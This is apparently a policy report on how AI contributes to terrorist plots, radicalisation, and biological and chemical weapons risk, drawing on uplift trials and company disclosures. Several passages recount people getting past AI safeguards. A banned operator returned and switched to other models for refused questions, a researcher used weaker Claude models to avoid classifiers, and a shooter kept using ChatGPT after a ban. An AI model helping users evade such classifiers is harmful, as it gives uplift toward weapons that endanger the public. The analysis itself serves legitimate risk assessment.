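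*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) sorts the uses of AI in its database of 2025 cases into three kinds. Plotters used AI to learn about subjects ranging from avoiding detection to explosives. They used it to visualise an attack, for example by generating pictures of the planned scene. They also used it to refine their tactics through a conversation that responded to their circumstances. A search engine works reasonably well for learning about these subjects but is much worse for refining tactics.

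*Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) lists several plots from 2025 in which extremists consulted AI. Authorities foiled one in Singapore, and another was an attempted knife attack on Israeli police officers. Attackers carried out three others: the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas and a stabbing at a school in Finland.

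AI may have contributed little to an attack that "involved AI", as the Finnish case shows. The 16-year-old attacker wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help, according to DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). Help with a manifesto may affect how people respond to a knife attack, but it doesn't make the attack itself more dangerous.

In May 2026, India's National Investigation Agency filed a charge sheet over a deadly bombing in Delhi the previous November. Subrahmanian reports that it alleges the main accused, who had links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn how to make an explosive device. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) describes the bombing as AI-assisted. The allegation supports that description, but it does not show that ChatGPT made him more capable of carrying out the attack, since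 he was also learning from videos and might have managed without the chatbot.

These cases are a small part of terrorist activity. Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) counts 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union in 2025, including failed and foiled ones, and finds that most attacks and plots involved lone actors or small cells using fairly simple methods. The total for 2024 was 58 (ASIS International). This fall, at a time when chatbots were spreading, suggests that they have not greatly increased the number of attacks overall, though many other things also changed. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found that security services saw a persistent threat that had not fundamentally changed. However, most of those reports appeared in 2025, too early to cover many of the AI cases.

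### New capability or a better search engine

Juelich's study argues that the Islamic State shares technical skills across its branches, so training like Boko Haram's has probably reached others. This is an inference, since nobody has yet done comparable interviews with another branch. There are also hints of AI use elsewhere. Researchers who study the drones of an al-Qaeda affiliate in Mali believe that it used AI to help modify them, and supporters of extremist groups share prompts and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

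Others, such as Rueben Dass, a researcher in Singapore, see chatbots as a new way to find information that was already available. He told DW that he expects more attacks to involve AI in some way, but doesn't expect AI to make attacks more successful or much more common. Adam Hadley, who directs the online watchdog Tech Against Terrorism, worries more about chatbots acting as coaches than about the information they provide. Unlike a manual, a chatbot can answer questions when a user gets stuck, so people who lacked the time or ability to work through a manual may now get further.

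Subrahmanian points out that untrained attackers often fail because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics, which coaching from a chatbot cannot remove.

The two readings are compatible because they mostly concern different people. They also imply different amounts of harm. If AI made each attack 5% deadlier, an insurgent group that carries out 100 attacks a year and kills three people in each would kill 15 more people a year. For a lone attacker who would have killed three people once, the expected increase would be 0.15 deaths. A gain too small to notice in European cases could matter a great deal in Nigeria.

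Better records could resolve much of the uncertainty about how much chatbots help plotters. Full chat logs would show what a plotter already knew, what the model refused, and whether the plan changed after an answer. Trial evidence could add the search history and a forensic examination of the weapon, which might show whether the attacker followed advice from the chatbot or from a video. Neither source would show how often plots succeed without AI, so researchers would also need to compare plots that used AI with similar plots from the same years and countries that did not.

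Twelve cases are too few to show whether chatbots make attacks more likely to succeed. Attackers completed 34 of the 58 terrorist attacks counted in the EU in 2024, or 59%. At that rate, about seven of twelve plots would succeed, and ten or more would succeed by chance roughly 7% of the time, so even ten successes would be weak evidence that AI had helped. Plotters who use chatbots may also be younger or less careful than others, and their chats may get them caught. Before long, almost every plotter will have used a chatbot for something, leaving few others to compare them with.

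Boko Haram may offer a better test, because its leaders restricted access. Researchers could compare attacks under commanders who received the training with attacks under commanders who did not, before and after the trainers came. The leaders probably chose their best commanders first, so researchers would need data on the earlier attacks to account for differences in skill.

### Chatbots and radicalisation

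A chatbot might also help turn someone into an attacker. Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the British government, warned in 2025 that "terrorist chatbots" could become a new route to radicalisation. He had used Character.ai, an app where people create and talk to AI characters, and a character presented as an Islamic State commander tried to recruit him.

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, at Windsor Castle. He was carrying a crossbow and intended to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks talking to Sarai, a companion chatbot on the app Replika, and had told it of his plan. A British court later convicted him of treason.

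Allen takes the warning seriously but finds little evidence for it so far. In December 2025 he could identify only one confirmed case, Chail's, in which a chatbot had helped a person radicalise himself towards political violence, though a French court was dealing with a young man whose case seemed similar. Chail also had mental health problems. Nothing indicated that real extremists had made the characters Allen tried. One, modelled on a fascist philosopher, recommended an Australian neo-Nazi group, while another, named after the Christchurch mosque attacker, talked nonsense. Users also have to seek out such characters, whereas a human recruiter can approach people.

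His argument works well against chatbots built to recruit, but it applies less to ordinary companion chatbots, such as Sarai, that agree with whatever the user believes. Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online threats, told DW that there isn't necessarily evidence that AI creates more terrorists, but that it can speed a person's path to violence by validating grievances. Glazzard and colleagues reply that radicalisation is a messy social process in which technology is rarely the cause. A single well-documented case is not enough to tell whether Sarai strengthened Chail's resolve or merely went along with it.

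The remedies differ too. Hall suggested a new offence of making or supplying a program designed to stir up hatred, which would cover a recruiting bot but not a companion chatbot that simply agrees with its user. In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) wants developers to test how models behave in long conversations that gradually escalate, which better fits Chail's case.

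### When a company must tell the police

Lone attackers once took advice from what Dass calls virtual planners, people in conflict zones who guided them through social media. Security services had a chance to intercept or infiltrate those contacts. If the adviser is a chatbot, the company that runs it may be the only one to see the warning signs.

The dispute over what companies should then do grew out of a school shooting rather than a plot by a terrorist group. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's misuse scans had detected her account the previous June, and that the company had banned it without telling the police. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI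 contacted the police only after the attack.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that teachers, students and the school's principal sued OpenAI in September, alleging that it knew of the plan and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone. The province sued later that month. According to one complaint, OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer the account to police. OpenAI answered that its reviewers found no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

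In December OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the suits. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn when a patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those numbers show that the safeguards were working, but also that refusing achieves little with someone who keeps coming back. OpenAI also says the shooter complained about newer updates, apparently those of autumn 2025, which implies that she kept using ChatGPT after the ban. A judge has refused to keep all of her conversations sealed, so the public may be able to assess how clear the warning was.

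Requiring companies to report every suspicion would swamp the police. If a service had 100 million users, ten of whom were planning an attack, a system that spotted nine of the ten and wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 other users would produce about 10,000 false reports, more than 1,100 for each real one. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, calls reporting every suspicion "just not workable" in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026). But OpenAI's system had already flagged this account and staff had reviewed it, so whether the police were told depended on the company's threshold for reporting.

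Each company now sets its own threshold for reporting threats. CKOM reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wants a single national threshold. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) proposes a law that would require companies to report clear threats, but acknowledges that such a law might not have resolved a case like Tumbler Ridge, where it wasn't clear that the danger was imminent. It therefore recommends sending difficult cases to an independent panel of experts. The Tyee's *Tumbler Ridge Tragedy AI Regulation Failure* (2026) also recommends using trained threat assessors, partly to avoid sending armed police straight to someone's door, and says privacy law should state when a company may disclose a conversation.

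Geist (2026) opposes a wider duty to disclose. He accepts in hindsight that a report would have done more good than the ban, but would judge a company on whether it had sound procedures and followed them. His objection is stronger against a law that would expose many innocent people's conversations than against a somewhat lower reporting threshold, since OpenAI lowered its own within weeks. The company said its revised rules would have sent the shooter's messages to police (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages*, 2026).

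Reporting is most likely to catch impulsive people who confide in a mainstream chatbot, and many of them will be young. Hadley says that teenagers and children make up a large proportion of those now being radicalised in Europe and the United States. Referring them to the police may be too severe, and closing their accounts may not be enough, so ISD asks companies to develop other ways of intervening.

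## Whether AI helps people make biological weapons

Terrorists have rarely used biological weapons, so researchers can't learn much from real cases and have run experiments. As a result, the evidence on biology is better than on most other kinds of misuse. However, the experiments use harmless substitutes for a weapon, and the largest of them tested models from 2025.

### Why a good answer is not a laboratory result

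Language models now beat experts on many written tests of biology. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, compared models with people who hold doctorates in the subject. The best models scored up to 60% higher than these experts on open-ended questions, and almost 90% higher on questions about experiments that had gone wrong. The experts averaged 44% on the questions about failed experiments, so the best models scored a little over 80%.

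A written test poses a clear question about a problem somebody has already noticed, but a novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, work out what to ask, judge whether the answer makes sense and then carry it out by hand. Laboratory evidence is also messier. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) points to failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests built from the figures in published papers may miss.

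*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested five AI agents on decisions from a real laboratory's work on drug discovery and genomics. At each of 20 points in that work, the agents received the records the laboratory had at the time and were asked what to do next. The two best agents, running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the scoring criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it. The scoring treated the laboratory's own decision as correct, so an agent may have lost marks for a different but sensible choice.

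Professional scientists also use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory, according to a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall reports on in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026).

Written tests still have some value as a warning. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many test questions no longer reveal anything about new models, but that recent gains were mainly on the hard questions thought to matter most for real risks.

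### Tacit knowledge

The usual explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to write down. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, include intuition in it and distinguish three kinds. The "weak" kind is expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't. The "somatic" kind is physical skill, such as a steady hand. The "communal" kind belongs to a team whose members each know part of the work. A chatbot may supply much of the weak kind, but users still have to practise the physical movements themselves.

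Jia and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, think the barrier is overrated. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and a whole procedure in weeks to months. Learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers takes years, but they argue that the simplest routes to causing harm don't require that skill. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer biological systems.

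These students had teachers, equipped laboratories and projects judged to be within their ability, so their success doesn't show that a beginner working alone would do as well. But the figures show that a great many people already have basic laboratory skills, so a lack of those skills cannot be what stops them from making a weapon.

*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* defends the older view, arguing that forecasts about AI give too much weight to knowledge that people can write down. A weapons programme, it argues, must also join many stages of work together and sustain an organisation that can do so. The failure of the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had scientists, fits this argument. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reply that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense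 of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that one determined person can learn difficult practical work, but it doesn't show how many others tried and failed, and living organisms pose different problems from explosives.

### The Active Site trial

Early trials asked people to write plans, not to do laboratory work. In 2024 RAND found that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trials in 2025 found that the company's newer models did help novices plan how to acquire a weapon. The paper also notes that some previous studies of this kind included only eight to ten people.

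Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, then ran the largest trial so far in a real laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Everyone received four hours of training in using chatbots. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without classifiers, the separate models that normally flag or block dangerous questions and answers.

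The trial lasted eight weeks, from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together approximated making a virus from its genetic sequence. They learned to measure small volumes of liquid, then tried to grow cells, assemble DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure genetic material. Staff told them the goals but gave no instructions, and the list of available materials included irrelevant ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

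Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues had chosen completion of the three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus) as the main measure. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it. The ratio of the two success rates, called the risk ratio, is:

*(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 5.2% ÷ 6.6% = 0.79*

From this figure alone, AI seems to have made success about a fifth less likely. But if two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18, and AI would have seemed to help. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the result, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. That range includes both no effect (a ratio of 1) and a doubling of the success rate with AI (a ratio of 2).

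The interval is wide because so few people finished. A standard approximation for the uncertainty in a risk ratio, on a logarithmic scale, is:

*√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) ≈ 0.65*

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5, because only four people in one group and five in the other finished. Multiplying the standard error of 0.65 by 1.96 and converting back from logarithms gives a factor of about 3.6. Dividing and multiplying the observed ratio of success rates, 0.79, by that factor gives a range of roughly 0.22 to 2.8, close to the interval Hong and colleagues calculated with a more exact method. With ten times as many participants and the same success rates, the range would have been about 0.53 to 1.18, which would have ruled out a doubling of the success rate.

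Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish. They planned the trial assuming that 19% would succeed with the internet and 40% with AI, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is still evidence against a very large effect from those models in that setting, since a fivefold gain lies well outside the interval.

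Results for the separate tasks were more favourable to AI, with the AI group succeeding more often in four of the five. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63%, which was a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days earlier.

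Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 86% that the effect is positive. They decided on this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. They also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. This progress matters even though it didn't lead to more people finishing, because people who get further in eight weeks might finish in twelve.

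The trial overstates a novice's chances of producing a weapon in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or join the separate tasks into one continuous effort. It may understate them in other ways, because real attackers might have years rather than weeks, and stronger motives than an hourly wage. Multiplying a tiny chance by 1.4 still leaves it tiny. If a novice's chance rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1.4 in 100,000, the total danger would depend mostly on how many people tried.

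### Why AI didn't help the novices more

Participants' reports are consistent with the idea that text is a poor way to teach practical skills. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The models also gave bad advice. In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND published a new analysis of the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). It concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces and method before doing any work by hand. The original study recorded 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but only 12 of them succeeded, so a lack of manual skill appeared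 to be the main problem.

According to the notebooks, however, many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people in the AI group used pieces and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the practical stage may therefore have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%), rather than the 12 in 56 (21%) that the original figures implied.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a correct plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Even so, some of the apparent barrier of tacit knowledge was a weakness in the models that developers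 have since corrected.

We can't infer from this finding how many more people would have produced the virus, which was a separate and difficult task. The finding also concerns advice that a computer can check. The new analysis doesn't show that better models would have taught anyone to keep cells alive.

### Much larger gains at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, found a much larger effect than the Active Site trial, which was published the same month. Novices answered difficult biology questions and worked on coding problems, either with several AI models or with the internet alone. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert results.

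The comparison with experts favors the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use AI, whereas the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. The groups were also small. Ten people without a scientific background did the written tests, alternating between AI and the internet, and 47 people who could program did the longer tasks. Some participants had experience testing language models, so they may have been better at using them than an ordinary novice.

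AI models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. Some of the novices' gain therefore came from passing on the model's answers, which they sometimes made worse. Passing on answers works well in a written test but not in a laboratory, where the model can't do the work itself.

The questions also came from tests that are hard to answer with a search engine, so the internet group's scores were low to begin with. In practical work, a patient person can solve many problems using videos and textbooks, especially with eight weeks and unlimited attempts. Suppose that 80% of people could eventually find a workable plan online, that AI raised this to 95%, and that 7% of those with a workable plan had the practical skill to carry it out. The share who finished would rise only from 5.6% to about 6.7%, even if AI users scored four times as high on the hardest questions.

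AISI's work falls between these two studies. It asked people without scientific training to write instructions for recovering a virus, and those who used AI had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of producing a feasible set (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have, which is 2.7 times the internet group's success rate. AISI then checked some AI-written instructions in a laboratory and confirmed that they could work.

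AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. AISI has published few details, and people who ask more questions may be more determined. In the Active Site trial, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

### Models and laboratories in 2026

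Nobody appears to have repeated the Active Site trial with models from 2026, so the best laboratory evidence is about models that are more than a year out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a trial with 2026 models could find a greater effect.

Developers have meanwhile made their own tests more realistic. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had to change the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and design ways to check its results. A simulation like this can show whether a model plans a long project sensibly, but not whether a beginner could follow the plan.

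Automation could reduce the need for people with laboratory skills. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and operate the equipment. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some of the equipment failures. AutoDNA worked only with DNA and related molecules, not with cells or animals, and its creators did not test whether a novice could do dangerous work with it. For now, a malicious user would need to build such a laboratory or persuade the owners of an existing one to run the experiment. Automated laboratories are a useful place for controls because their owners could check requests and refuse them.

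### Trained users and specialised design tools

Trials with novices leave out trained biologists, who might gain the most from AI. They can recognise a bad answer, ask a better question and do the laboratory work. They may lack only knowledge of an unfamiliar speciality, which a language model can often supply. Far fewer people have this training than have access to a chatbot, but each of them starts with a much better chance of success.

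There is some evidence that AI helps experts with planning. Anthropic tested its 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview by having biologists with doctorates plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with the model scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though none of the plans was fully workable. No published trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experts in the laboratory.

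Experts can also use specialised biology tools, such as the AI program that designed the 16 new viruses at Stanford University. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 advanced tools for potential misuse and rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. The rating reflects what a tool could contribute to harm, not whether anyone has misused it or whether a novice could.

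Users of these tools still have to choose a suitable one, give it the right data and judge whether the result is plausible. They also need laboratory tests to find out whether a design works in a living system. A group without the skill to make a known organism would gain little from a design for a new one. The tools therefore matter less for the beginners in the trials than for well-equipped scientists, who might use them to produce something more harmful than what exists in nature.

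AI agents may reduce the skill a person needs to use biological tools. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven agents and found that they could select biological tools and begin to operate them. The researchers recommend further testing whether agents can also produce useful designs. If agents can, a user would no longer need to know how to run the software, but would still need to physically make what was designed and test it.

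Restricting the tools may not work for long either. Some developers publish only part of the information about a tool, partly to limit misuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns that general-purpose AI could help users imitate a restricted tool from published papers and free software, or restore abilities that its developers had removed. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of this possibility, built with SecureBio, in which AI coding agents try to recreate published tools from limited information. If agents become reliable at this, withholding a tool will do little more than delay people who have a capable agent and enough computing power.

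Many biological tools and datasets are already public. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND researchers find these open resources, including those from universities, more concerning. One of those researchers proposes tiers of access, with the most easily misused datasets reserved for legitimate scientists. This could slow research, because the same data can help cure diseases, and it would do little about data that people have already copied.

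The Belfer Center expects the most immediate danger to come from language models and open tools lowering barriers for inexperienced people by helping them find literature and correct mistakes. The trials support this for written work, but they have not yet shown that AI help leads to many more successes in the laboratory.

### Five research projects that used Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which people had used its Claude models for biological research that could support weapons development. It said it knew of no other company that had released such evidence. The users were working scientists, mostly in state-linked settings, and Anthropic did not accuse them of intending harm. It withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its account.

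In one case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which would have made a virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that sold access to AI models to dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform's operator returned within days of being banned and later used other companies' models for questions that Claude would refuse, so the refusals kept Claude out of some of the work but did not end the research.

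In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how an animal virus adapts to mammals. The researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked this subject. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models provided mainly clerical help with planning, data analysis and writing. A third user had a more capable model draft a complete grant application, including the central hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed this because the project aimed to weaken a virus, but knowing what weakens a virus can also help someone strengthen it.

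The last two cases concerned toxins, which can poison people but can't spread between them. Both researchers described largely medical aims and worked within state-supported programmes. One of them asked Claude to keep the identity of some substances vague in official progress reports. The classifiers let most of this work through by design, since Anthropic had built them to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users.

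Some details are less suspicious than they look. Anthropic treats the researchers' efforts to hide their location and identity as a warning sign, but it doesn't offer its models in their countries, so a scientist there would have to hide their location to use the models even for research on crop diseases. Vague progress reports might be meant to hide weapons work or just unpublished research. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it regards as adversarial and found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

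Scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. In a programme like that, an AI company that read every message might still find no sign of harmful intent.

The five cases show that capable scientists want these models for sensitive research and will go to some trouble to get them. They also show that it is hard to tell medical research from weapons research from a conversation. They are not evidence about terrorists, who lack the training and laboratories of the people Anthropic describes.

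### How British officials assess the threat

On 13 October 2026 Sir Ken McCallum, head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that he said the outcome he feared had not yet occurred. Earlier in the year MI5 had set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre to combine its knowledge of suspects with technical advice from AISI and other agencies. This could fill a gap in the trials, which measure what volunteers can do but not how many people with harmful aims are trying to make such weapons.

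Eleven days later the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, with up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will use AI to strengthen the country's resilience to biological threats. If this work leads to faster detection or treatment of disease, it will also help in a natural epidemic, so the investment could be worthwhile even if AI adds little to what terrorists can do.

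## Chemical weapons and the control of materials

Unlike a virus, a chemical weapon does not spread from its victims to other people, so its worst case is far smaller. The chemical weapons that terrorists have used since 2001 have also been crude. CTC Sentinel's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) predicts that AI will give terrorists more dangerous weapons, but that forecast is about pathogens rather than chemicals.

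### Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese cult, released a nerve agent in the Tokyo underground. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* reports that thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured. The cult is the best historical test of what limits a non-state group, because it had most of what such groups usually lack. It had money, scientists, its own laboratories and years of near freedom from the police, who were wary of investigating a registered religion.

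Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed completely. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* recounts that the cult set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990, made large amounts of a bacterial toxin and sprayed it from trucks near American bases, the Imperial Palace and the parliament. Crude production methods left the toxin harmless, and nobody noticed the attacks. In 1993 the cult released anthrax over a neighbourhood, where some pets and birds died but no people fell ill. Rosenau's *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001) concludes that mass killing with biological weapons may be much harder than many had claimed.

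The chemical programme got further. In June 1994 the cult killed eight people with the same nerve agent in the city of Matsumoto, and the police did not trace the attack to the cult in time to prevent the one in Tokyo. But the plant the cult had built to make the agent in bulk never worked as intended, and members prepared the material for the Tokyo attack in haste because they expected a police raid. The bombs that jihadists put on commuter trains in Madrid in 2004 killed more than 190 people and required far less investment.

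*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the main study of the cult's weapons work, draws on accounts from insiders. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, explained the difference between the cult's biological and chemical programmes by saying that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas in chemistry "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

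If chemistry depends more on written instructions than biology does, an AI system that writes good instructions could matter more in chemistry. But Danzig was talking about trained people, who can already find and follow written procedures. An untrained person might gain more from a chatbot but would still lack the training Danzig assumed. The trials of novices in biology can't show which effect is larger, because the skills they tested, such as keeping cells alive, have no real equivalent in making a poison.

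The cult's persistence is also worrying. Bleek finds in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* that repeated failures did not deter it. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a group that makes five independent attempts has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. Raising the chance per attempt to 15% brings that to 56%. These figures assume that nobody stops the group between attempts. Nobody stopped Aum for about five years, but a group that drew police attention after its first failure would not have the same freedom. The cult's history therefore supports ordinary policing as much as limits on information.

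### A drug-discovery model turned to poisons

The best-known demonstration of AI's chemical risk predates ChatGPT. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, uses AI to look for new medicines, and its software normally avoids toxic molecules. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes how the company's researchers made it look for toxic ones instead, in an exercise that began as a thought experiment. In about six hours the model proposed tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be potent chemical weapons, according to Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) calls the result a "wake-up call" for companies that use such software and had given little thought to its misuse.

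The researchers did not make any of the molecules. A prediction of toxicity can be wrong, and even a correct one doesn't show that anyone could produce the substance, store it or use it as a weapon. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, calls the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable, partly because more than enough chemical weapons are already known.

His point is strong for terrorists. Aum Shinrikyo chose a well-known molecule and had difficulty producing and using it, so it did not need a new one. A list of 40,000 candidates would have given its chemists substances with no track record, each of which they would have had to learn to make. The marginal risk, which Kapoor and Narayanan ask about, is therefore low for that kind of group.

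The demonstration matters more for controls that depend on lists. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits using any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. But the declarations and routine inspections that enforce the treaty in industry concentrate on listed chemicals, so a new substance might be harder to notice. Well-equipped laboratories with experienced chemists are best placed to exploit this, and they more often work for governments than for terrorists.

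### Current assessments of chemical risk

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, asked a group of experts to assess AI. Their report, OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), finds that AI is already changing how chemists plan the production of a compound and predict its properties. It warns that the same tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. The group focused on developments relevant to the OPCW's work and left out speculative, long-term ones.

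The experts pay particular attention to laboratories that combine AI with automated equipment. Most of these are still in advanced research centres, but commercial versions are spreading, and users can operate some remotely. If a laboratory needs fewer skilled people on site, inspectors may lose some of the signs they have used to recognise weapons work. The experts therefore want the OPCW to develop indicators of AI misuse and share them with governments. They also think inspectors could benefit from using AI to find inconsistencies in governments' declarations or to identify chemicals from sensor readings.

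The report's main finding on misuse is about what could happen. It does not establish how much AI has helped anyone so far. AI companies have a similar difficulty. Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, a model crosses a single threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat of either type. In July 2025, as a precaution, the company began treating its most capable systems as having reached that threshold. The tests it published with the first of these systems mostly covered biology, so they provided much less evidence about chemistry.

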